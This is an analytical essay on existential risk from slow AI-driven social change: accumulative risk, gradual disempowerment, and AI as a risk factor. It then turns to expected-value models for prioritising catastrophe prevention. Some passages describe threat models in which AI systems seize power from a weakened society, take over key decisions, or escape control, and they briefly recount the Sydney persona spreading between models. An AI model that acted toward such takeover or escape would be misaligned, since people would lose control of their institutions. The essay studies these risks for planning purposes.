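Slow social change could end in an existential catastrophe in at least two ways. Society could become so fragile that a shock it would once have survived destroys it for good, or people could gradually lose control of their institutions without any shock. Researchers have described both in detail, but they haven't shown that either is likely. Their weakest claim is that people could never recover.

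### Many harms, then a shock

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the usual picture, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In her alternative, **accumulative risk**, smaller harms from AI add up and interact, society becomes less able to recover from each one, and eventually some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission does much damage.

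Her example is set in 2040 and begins with separate harms. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda pollute public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These harms then make each other worse. People who can't tell real evidence from fake stop trusting officials, and companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income for the unemployed. As a result, institutions are less trusted and have less money when the shock comes.

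The shock is an AI-driven cyberattack that cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and order is harder to restore because years of disinformation have divided them. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making more errors because conditions have changed. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society with stronger institutions might have survived the same attack.

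Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to produce a total much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. He assumes that at first no single actor dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions, so the argument doesn't need to start with a superintelligence that wants to take over.

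Bales explains how very different harms could interact. Some reduce society's ability to deal with any problem. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and guards may see little reason to act. Repeated attacks can also use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in Britain. Suppose a government can contain ten serious incidents a year, and cyberattacks and accidents cause six each. It could handle either problem alone, but together they leave two incidents uncontained. If disinformation reduces its capacity to eight, four are uncontained.

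Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, while the three endings Bales discusses are about who holds power. A small elite could gain lasting control, AI systems could come to make most of the important decisions, or AI could deliberately seize power from a society too weakened to resist. The last is an abrupt takeover with slow social causes, so it fits both of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses.

Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, as NASA studies how a mission could fail. He deliberately leaves out AI's benefits and focuses on interactions that make things worse, although he notes that a dramatic accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

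Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within a year or two. A better reason to fear a worldwide collapse is that it might leave no unaffected region to help the others rebuild.

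### Losing control without a shock

**Gradual disempowerment** is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these systems serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, attention and consent. People visibly steer them through voting and consumer choice. The dependence on people matters at least as much, but it's easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI can do the same jobs better or more cheaply, that dependence disappears, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

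#### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by doing work that firms need. If AI does that work, the income no longer goes to them. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to faster rivals, and people stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which makes them even less useful.

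Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people eventually struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that the process could start before AI replaces anyone. It predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the most productive teams are those whose human members let AI shape the values expressed in their work, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still nominally doing it.

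*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival view, the replacement doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over some or most human tasks but people to still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from the writer Beren Millidge, that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning property, then, may not preserve influence. But the aristocrats didn't starve, and they lost their power to other people, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

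The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected workers to receive 45% of US output in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid, so firms would still need a great deal of human labour.

#### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with those communities, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems can now write and recommend what people read, and they may increasingly exchange ideas with each other. An idea could then spread among AI systems even if it harmed people.

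Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, but the personality spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

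#### The state

Governments need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. If it could tax AI companies and automate its police and army, it would need its citizens less and have less reason to invest in them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on revenue from oil or similar resources and can be less attentive to their citizens.

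#### Why the three might not correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy government's attempts to repair a failing economy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can afford to eat, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. If it regulates AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what people can say. Companies that profit from AI can also spend more on lobbying and advertising. As the economy, government and culture each serve people less well, they become less able to keep one another in check.

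*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because people's values determine how they vote and what they regulate. As evidence, it cites a 2014 work for the claim that recommendation algorithms have already changed election results. But Bales judges that disinformation campaigns, a related influence, have plausibly had little effect on elections so far.

### AI as a risk factor

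Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the weaker claim that AI which already exists or is in development can make other existential catastrophes more likely. Following Toby Ord, they call anything with this effect a **risk factor**. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could encourage countries to develop and use nuclear or biological weapons.

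They describe several ways AI could have a similar effect:

- Competition over AI raises tension between nuclear powers and makes a first strike more likely.
- Recommendation algorithms spread false claims about vaccines, so fewer people cooperate during a pandemic.
- Disinformation delays action on climate change.
- Developers racing each other neglect safety, and one of them builds a highly capable system that doesn't share human goals.

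AI doesn't change the chance of an asteroid impact, but a divided society may be worse at preparing for one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen allow one case in which today's AI could do more than contribute to other risks. If surveillance technology helped a repressive regime take hold and last, the regime itself would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's claim is easier to defend than accumulative risk or gradual disempowerment, because AI's own effects don't have to be irreversible; they only have to make some other disaster more likely. But the two chose not to weigh AI's benefits. AI that speeds up vaccine development, for example, might reduce pandemic risk more than disinformation increases it.

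### How well do the arguments hold up?

#### Societies may correct course

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that worsens the decline but omit feedback that would slow it. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely because countries differ. The EU, for example, may cushion job losses better than the US.

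The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries along the way. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate it and reply that noticing the problem may not be enough, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't.

They also have a reply based on their main argument. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Film studios agreed to limits on AI in 2023 because they needed writers. Jedlička's examples come from times when employers still needed people, so they show that people will resist but not that resistance will keep working. But employers won't stop needing people overnight, and people could use their bargaining power while they have it. Much therefore depends on whether they become alarmed early enough.

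*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments keep providing emergency relief to industries in visible trouble but fail to deal with the slower loss of people's economic role before it is too late. This failure is plausible, but the scenario is not evidence that it will happen.

Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could alone set off a major social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity". A society might avoid gradual disempowerment but suffer a civil war instead.

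#### Would aligned AI protect people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Such systems might therefore fail to prevent disempowerment, even if they warned of it. For example, two rival states might be deciding whether to let AI make military decisions. If only one does, it gains an advantage in speed, but if both do, the advantage disappears and both have given up some human control. An honest AI adviser to either state might still recommend going ahead, because the other state could do so first.

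The advisers might instead help the states negotiate a treaty and check that both obey it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, so they think aligned AI could help but wouldn't be enough on its own. Whether it would be enough depends largely on whether rivals can make agreements they trust.

Whether slow social change ends in catastrophe also depends on whose wishes the AI follows. Bales expects many systems to serve one company or country at the expense of others, or to pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as GDP, instead of human wellbeing. An AI system can be perfectly aligned with a dictator without helping his citizens.

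#### When would the loss be permanent?

A temporary loss of influence isn't an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and have no realistic way of regaining it. Kasirzadeh leaves setting critical thresholds to other work, and Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among the questions that still need research.

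Even a small yearly chance of recovery makes permanent disempowerment unlikely. If people living under AI-run institutions have a 1% chance each year of regaining control, the chance that they are still powerless is about 61% after 50 years (0.99^50) and only 0.004% after 1,000 years. For disempowerment to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, their yearly chance of regaining control would have to be about 0.07%.

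The chance to reverse harmful social changes might shrink over time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that essential infrastructure could become so dependent on AI that removing it would risk collapse, while people lose the skills to run it themselves. Automated security forces might also be immune to the mutinies and coups that bring down human regimes.

Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. According to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths during colonoscopies found 21% fewer when the AI was taken away. In the paper's mathematical model, human skill collapses once AI becomes capable enough, and then recovers extremely slowly. The model also predicts that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most of the skill.

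Recovery is slow in the model partly because it assumes that learning requires existing skill, but people can also learn from books, recordings and perhaps AI itself. The model is about ability, not political control, and people can lose many skills and still choose their government.

#### Could evidence show that the theory is wrong?

In response to the complaint that accumulative risk is too complex to predict, Kasirzadeh argues that the complexity is realistic and that researchers could use simulations and monitoring to look for warning signs. That is a reason to study accumulative risk, but it doesn't make the theory testable. If everything can interact with everything else, a quiet decade might mean that society is coping or that hidden strain is building. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which measurements would count against the theory.

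Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. Their central claim is also testable in principle. If institutions serve people largely because they need them, we would expect governments to treat people worse as that need declines.

The evidence on this is mixed. Many oil-rich states are authoritarian, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. The last two cases suggest that established democratic institutions can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and nobody knows whether the protection would last if hardly anyone worked.

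If workers' share of output in a country fell to, say, 30% and its government remained as responsive to voters as before, that would be good evidence against the theory. Rising wages early on would be weaker evidence, because in one simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

### What this does to the numbers

A forecaster can include these arguments in an estimate by considering two kinds of future. Let C be an existential catastrophe by some date, and S be severe social erosion before it, such as courts and elections that no longer work in most large countries. Then

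P(C) = P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not S) × P(not S)

Suppose that severe erosion has a 20% chance, and that catastrophe has a 15% chance if erosion happens and a 3% chance if it doesn't. These values are invented, and they give

0.15 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 3% + 2.4% = 5.4%

Someone who considered only disasters striking a society that works as well as today's would estimate the risk at 3%. In this example, more than half of the total risk comes from the 20% of futures in which society has eroded. The table shows how the estimate changes with different views about social erosion.

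| View | P(S) | P(C given S) | P(C given not S) | P(C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 20% | 15% | 3% | 5.4% |
| Societies usually correct course early | 5% | 15% | 3% | 3.6% |
| Erosion makes no difference to the risk | 20% | 3% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Erosion is often irreversible | 20% | 50% | 3% | 12.4% |

The formula doesn't show that erosion causes the extra risk, because rapid AI progress could cause both. Suppose rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening. With it, erosion has a 50% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance. Without it, those chances are 10% and 2%. Suppose also that erosion has no effect on catastrophe, so preventing it wouldn't reduce the risk. The chance of catastrophe is still 6.4% in futures with erosion and 3.0% in those without, because rapid progress is more common in futures with erosion.

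The extra 2.4 points in the first example also shouldn't automatically be added to an existing forecast. An expert who gave a 5% chance of catastrophe may already have considered futures in which society has eroded, and the formula is a way to check whether she did.

#### Catastrophes that a count of deaths would miss

LEAP's threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, leaves out permanent disempowerment that kills nobody. It can also leave out mass deaths that happen slowly. If AI caused the deaths of 10% of the population every five years, and births only balanced other deaths, the population would fall by 88% in a century without crossing the threshold.

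Some gradual processes would cross LEAP's threshold, so a forecast of mass death can include some disasters with slow social causes. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. If everyone died at a steady rate over ten years, half of humanity would die in the first five, far more than LEAP requires.

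#### Counting the overlap once

It would be tempting to add an estimate for disempowerment to an estimate for mass death, but some futures include both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that its category of permanent loss of agency may overlap with extinction, since extinct people have no influence either. If M is mass death and D is permanent disempowerment, the chance of at least one is

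P(M or D) = P(M) + P(D) − P(M and D)

Suppose a forecaster gives mass death a 5% chance, permanent disempowerment 8%, and both together 3%. The chance of at least one is then 10%. A survey question about mass death alone would miss half of this risk. Adding the two estimates would give 13%, because it counts the futures with both outcomes twice.

Without the 3%, we would know only that the total lies between 8% and 13%. Critch called his 50% "additional", which suggests that he had already left out the overlap with other routes to extinction. When two estimates come from different surveys, the overlap is usually unknown, because neither group was asked about both outcomes together.

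## How should probability and severity be combined when priorities are set?

The standard method is to compare dangers by their **expected loss**, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A planner who relies on this measure alone gives priority to the danger with the largest expected loss. Years of life can serve as the common unit for deaths and social harms.

### A worked example

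Suppose that an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening by 2050 and would kill 830 million people, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 35 years. Suppose also that a harmful social change, such as widespread loneliness, has a 60% chance. It would affect 830 million people for 20 years, and each year would cost each of them the equivalent of 0.02 years of life. The 2% is the median attributed to LEAP's experts, and 830 million deaths is roughly LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe. The other inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration. The expected losses are

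0.02 × 830 million × 35 ≈ 580 million life-years for the catastrophe

0.60 × 830 million × 0.02 × 20 ≈ 200 million life-years for the social change

The catastrophe is one-thirtieth as likely as the social change, but its expected loss is nearly three times as large. The order reverses once the yearly loss from the social change passes about 0.058 life-years. A loss of 0.02 life-years means that a person would give up about one week of life per year to avoid the harm, and 0.058 means about three weeks. The ranking therefore depends on whether a year of loneliness is as bad as losing one week of life or three, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

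#### What changes the order

The example counts only people alive today. If one catastrophe in ten ended in extinction, the other 7.5 billion people would also lose 35 years each, and a next generation of 8.3 billion would lose perhaps 70 years each. The expected loss from catastrophe would rise to about 2.3 billion life-years, and it would grow with every further generation counted. But future people can inherit social harms too. If no catastrophe ended in extinction and the social harm lasted more than 58 years, the social change would have the larger expected loss. Counting future generations therefore favours preventing whichever harm is harder to undo.

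Discounting gives less weight to later losses. At 3% a year, a life-year lost 24 years from now counts for about half as much as one lost today. If the catastrophe strikes at the end of 2050 and the social harm begins now, discounting reduces the weight of the catastrophe more, and a discount rate of about 3.5% reverses their order of priority. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and will probably be richer later. Discounting life is harder to justify, because a child who dies in 2050 loses as much as one who dies today.

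The ranking also depends on how the planner combines different people's welfare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes three rules that an AI system or a human planner might follow: maximise total welfare, average welfare, or the welfare of the worst-off person. Under the average rule, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity and left the survivors as well off as before would not count as a loss, which is a good reason to reject that rule.

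A milder version of the third rule gives extra weight to people who are already badly off. If the social harm falls mainly on poor or isolated people and the planner counts their losses three times, the expected loss from that harm rises to about 600 million life-years, just above the catastrophe's. But the planner might also give extra weight to people who die young, since losing 35 years leaves almost anyone among the worst off.

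A harmful social change may also have benefits. If AI companions take 0.02 life-years a year from people through lost friendships but give them 0.015 in comfort, the net expected loss is only 50 million life-years. These benefits should count only if reducing the harm would mean giving them up. For example, AI may also cure diseases, but those cures should not offset the harm of loneliness if people can have them without it.

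| Assumption changed | Catastrophe (million life-years) | Social change (million life-years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 580 | 200 |
| One catastrophe in ten is extinction, and one future generation counts | 2,270 | 200 |
| The social harm lasts 100 years | 580 | 1,000 |
| 3% yearly discount | 175 | 150 |
| 5% yearly discount | 83 | 126 |
| The social harm counts three times because it falls on the worst off | 580 | 600 |
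| The social change also brings benefits | 580 | 50 |

### From the size of a problem to the next dollar

The next dollar should go where it would do the most good, which isn't always the larger problem. How much good it would do also depends on whether anyone knows how to reduce the problem (**tractability**), how much others are already doing (**neglectedness**), and whether the work can wait.

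Suppose that half of the catastrophe's 2% chance is removable, and that each billion dollars removes 1% of the remaining removable risk. The first billion lowers the chance by 0.01 percentage points and saves 2.9 million expected life-years, at about $340 each. Suppose also that a billion dollars spent on the social harm removes 1% of it, which saves 2.0 million life-years at about $500 each. Preventing catastrophe is then the better use of money at first, but each further billion removes less risk than the one before. After about $38 billion has been spent on preventing catastrophe, the next billion would do as much good spent on the social harm, and the planner should start funding both.

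If the first billion could instead remove 3% of the social harm, each life-year would cost about $170, and the planner should start with that problem even though it is a third as large. All these rates of return are assumptions. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and little more is known about the effect of the same sum on loneliness.

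The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses similar criteria in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. It ranks the challenges from advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems because of their scale and urgency and because so few people work on them. It estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important ones. Its list includes both human extinction and a small group gaining lasting power over everyone else, so the ranking doesn't put sudden disasters ahead of political change.

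The fact that few people work on a problem suggests that easy opportunities remain, but people may be avoiding it because they can't see how to help. It's also harder to count the people working on AI's social effects, since teachers, trade unions and labour economists deal with them in their ordinary jobs. These groups will probably respond to visible harm without special funding, which reduces the value of an extra dollar, but a catastrophe may happen without earlier visible harm to prompt a response.

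The timing of a harm can matter more than its size when priorities are set. Research on controlling a dangerous AI system is of little use after the system has escaped, while a school can still change its homework policy in 2035. Some social harms also have to be addressed before it is too late. If a profession stops training beginners, for example, it will eventually have nobody left who can teach them.

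### What risk is faster growth worth?

Economists have asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

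Jones values a year of life in the US at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. The left side is then 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, they have more to lose by dying, and they should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

In these models, how long people should run the AI depends on **risk aversion**, which measures how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk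 of extinction is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start.

In a second model, the whole extinction risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Without AI, the economy in this model grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption, 100-year lives |
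| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because people in rich countries are already fairly close to that ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they add years of life, which are also what extinction would take away. In Jones's simplest example, which has no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify up to a 50% chance of extinction, because a 50% chance of twice as many life-years gives the same expected total. Many people would see this as an objection to maximising expected life-years.

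The first model also assumes that consumption stays flat without AI. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, extends Jones's work to allow for growth without AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. It also adds the option of pausing to work on safety.

#### Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter limit on acceptable extinction risk. They compare a world in which people keep control and the economy grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over all important decisions and growth reaches 30%. A planner with risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate should accept the takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, it would have to be at least 196 years away for the planner to accept.

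The limit is very sensitive to risk aversion, falling from 45% at a risk aversion of 1 to about 1 in 87,000 at 2. Jones's limit at a risk aversion of 2 was 4.9%, although he assumed much slower growth with AI.

Most of the gap comes from how the two models value life. For risk aversion of 1.5, welfare in Growiec and Prettner's model is

W = 2 × [1/ρ − 1/(√C × (ρ + g/2))]

where ρ is the discount rate, g is growth and C is today's consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level. The acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of welfare without the takeover to welfare with it. Their figure of 0.28% follows if C is about 47,000:

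1 − 66.429/66.615 ≈ 0.28%

For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, that puts subsistence at $1 a year. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. To match Jones's value, C would have to be 16, and the acceptable risk would then be

1 − 53.76/63.89 ≈ 16%

The 0.28% therefore depends mainly on an extremely high value of life and shouldn't be taken as the result of ordinary caution.

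Both models also assume much faster growth than most economists expect. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast US growth of only 3.5% in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid. If the takeover raised growth to 5% instead of 30%, Growiec and Prettner's limit would fall from 0.28% to 0.11%, because there would be less to gain from taking the risk.

They also calculate that, with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth an economy recovers from a fall of that size in about seven years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But that conclusion also requires evidence that more spending would reduce the risk, because willingness to pay only measures what safety would be worth if money could buy it.

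Slow social harm matters in their model only through its effect on the yearly chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. They suggest that lost purpose and weaker social ties could build up as the economy grows and raise that chance. If the chance levels off, their baseline planner accepts at most about 1 in 11,000 a year in the long run, and if it keeps rising with consumption, the planner never accepts the takeover. But well-being in the model depends only on consumption and survival, so a society that became rich and lonely would count as no worse off, and the result can't help someone who thinks loneliness is bad in itself.

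### How much is prevention worth?

A later model by Jones includes the effectiveness of spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks what share of GDP they should spend on making it safer. If s is that share, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious value. With a 1% risk of extinction and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of GDP a year to reduce the risk.

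A government that values a life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 per person to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the US. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount, but the response shows that societies sometimes accept large costs to avoid risks of this size.

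His full model starts with a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Assumption changed | Best spending (share of GDP per year) |
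| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values for them. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. But in 33.1% of them it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact right number.

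In the worked example, the best amount to spend is zero. A 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 gives each person about a 0.08% chance per decade of being killed. With Jones's other baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds about 0.24%. At the same 2% probability, the catastrophe would have to kill nearly 30% of humanity on average to reach that level. The death toll could be that high, because LEAP's definition sets only a minimum.

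A better reason to doubt the zero is that Jones's estimate of effectiveness may be far too low for the first few billion dollars. If spending a full year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk, the first billion would remove about 0.002% of it. The example about the next dollar assumed 1%, roughly 400 times as much. Neither figure is based on measurements, and some early safety work may be cheap and useful even if returns then fall quickly.

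In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley agree with Jones that the case for more prevention doesn't depend on future generations. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on an argument that gives great weight to future people, because that argument would justify prevention even if it placed extreme burdens on people alive today.

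### Objections to expected value

#### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A planner who maximises expected value can prefer a tiny chance of an enormous gain to the certainty of a large one. Philosophers call this **fanaticism**. Suppose that one project will certainly save a million lives and another has a one-in-a-billion chance of securing a future for 10 quadrillion people. The second saves 10 million lives on average, so the planner should choose it, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Under this rule, a speculative project can outrank a well-tested one if its advocates claim a large enough benefit.

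In Jones's 2023 model, an infinite benefit, like an infinite loss, can decide whether a risk of extinction is worth taking, almost regardless of its probability. If risk aversion is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any extinction risk short of certainty, a result that Jones finds unappealing. If well-being has a ceiling, people don't discount the future and AI doesn't lengthen lives, even infinite consumption doesn't justify any risk, because an endless future is at stake.

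One response is to put a ceiling on value, as models with higher risk aversion do for consumption. But if the value of saving lives had a ceiling, another million deaths would hardly matter near that ceiling. Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. But if developers released 1,000 AI systems, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a planner who assessed each release separately would ignore every one, although together they would carry a risk of about 5%.

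The objection is weak against the worked example. The catastrophe there has a 2% chance of happening, and people insure against less likely disasters. It also has the larger expected loss, even without counting future people. The objection is stronger when someone justifies a small project by multiplying its tiny effect on the chance of extinction by trillions of future lives.

#### Probabilities with little support

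Estimates that rest on less evidence deserve less weight, and estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are especially unreliable. A planner can allow for this without abandoning expected value. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to the 2% estimate being right and a 50% chance to the true risk being negligible. Her probability of catastrophe is then 1%, and the expected loss from it falls to 290 million life-years, still more than the 200 million from the social change. The social change would rank higher only if her confidence in the 2% estimate fell below about a third.

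This correction has to apply to both sides, because the 60% chance of social harm and the 0.02 life-years are also assumptions and could easily be too high. Her average should also allow for Englander's point that the risk of catastrophe could be higher.

If a foundation ranks 20 causes using rough estimates, the top cause probably ranks first partly because somebody overestimated it. The rougher the estimates, the more the foundation should lower that cause's score before committing its whole budget.

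#### Is one large risk worse than many small ones?

By expected value, the certain death of 10% of people is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Each person faces a 10% chance of death in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think the two are different, and that the acceptable extinction risk might be lower in a model that reflected this. The difference is easy to explain if one cares about things that outlast individuals, such as families, languages or unfinished science, because survivors of the first disaster could continue them, while extinction would end them.

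This is a reason to count more kinds of loss, which expected value allows. Someone could also be more averse to a risk shared by the whole population than to separate individual risks, even if the losses were identical. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary explanation for this attitude: a population can recover from scattered deaths through births, but not from a disaster that kills everyone. This explanation doesn't show that a government should adopt the attitude, but a democratic government has some reason to respect a preference that most voters share.

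#### Rights and democracy

Suppose a government could lower the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.5% by monitoring every computer in the world. That would save about 145 million expected life-years. If monitoring takes the equivalent of nine hours of life a year from each of 8.3 billion people for ten years, the total loss is about 83 million life-years, and expected value favours the policy. A defender of privacy can accept these numbers and still object that a net benefit alone doesn't justify reading innocent people's messages.

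Democracy raises a similar problem. People who lose the power to remove their rulers have lost something even if the rulers keep them healthy and comfortable. One could assign the loss a number of life-years, but no experiment would settle a disagreement about the number. People may also think that who decides matters independently of the result.

The models also obscure a disagreement over whose preferences count. In Jones's model, poorer people have more to gain from growth than richer people, so they should accept more extinction risk for it. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders or company executives may make the decision for everyone, and may be unusually willing to take risks. Even a correct calculation of the average person's interests wouldn't show that those few had the authority to act on it.

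Defenders of expected value reply that a government still has to choose between risks even if it refuses to compare them. How it divides its budget between preventing pandemics and protecting elections implies a view about their relative importance, even if nobody states it.

This reply works well for budgets but less well for rights. A government can rule out mass surveillance and use expected value to choose among the remaining policies, but it would still have to decide whether the ban holds whatever the consequences. Many people who believe in rights would allow an exception to prevent the death of a large part of humanity. Probability then matters again, because a certain disaster would justify stronger measures than a 2% chance of one.

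#### Irreversible losses and keeping options open

A simple calculation of expected loss can also go wrong by treating a decision as now or never. Suppose that a new AI system has a 90% chance of bringing 100 units of benefit and a 10% chance of doing 800 units of permanent harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10

Now suppose that five years of testing would reveal whether the system is safe, and that the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 80. The developer would release it only if the tests went well, which has an expected value of

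0.9 × 80 = 72

Waiting is much better, although releasing the system now also has a positive expected value. The difference of 62 is the value of keeping the option open. If people could reverse the harm after losing only 50 units, releasing the system immediately would be worth 85 and they shouldn't wait.

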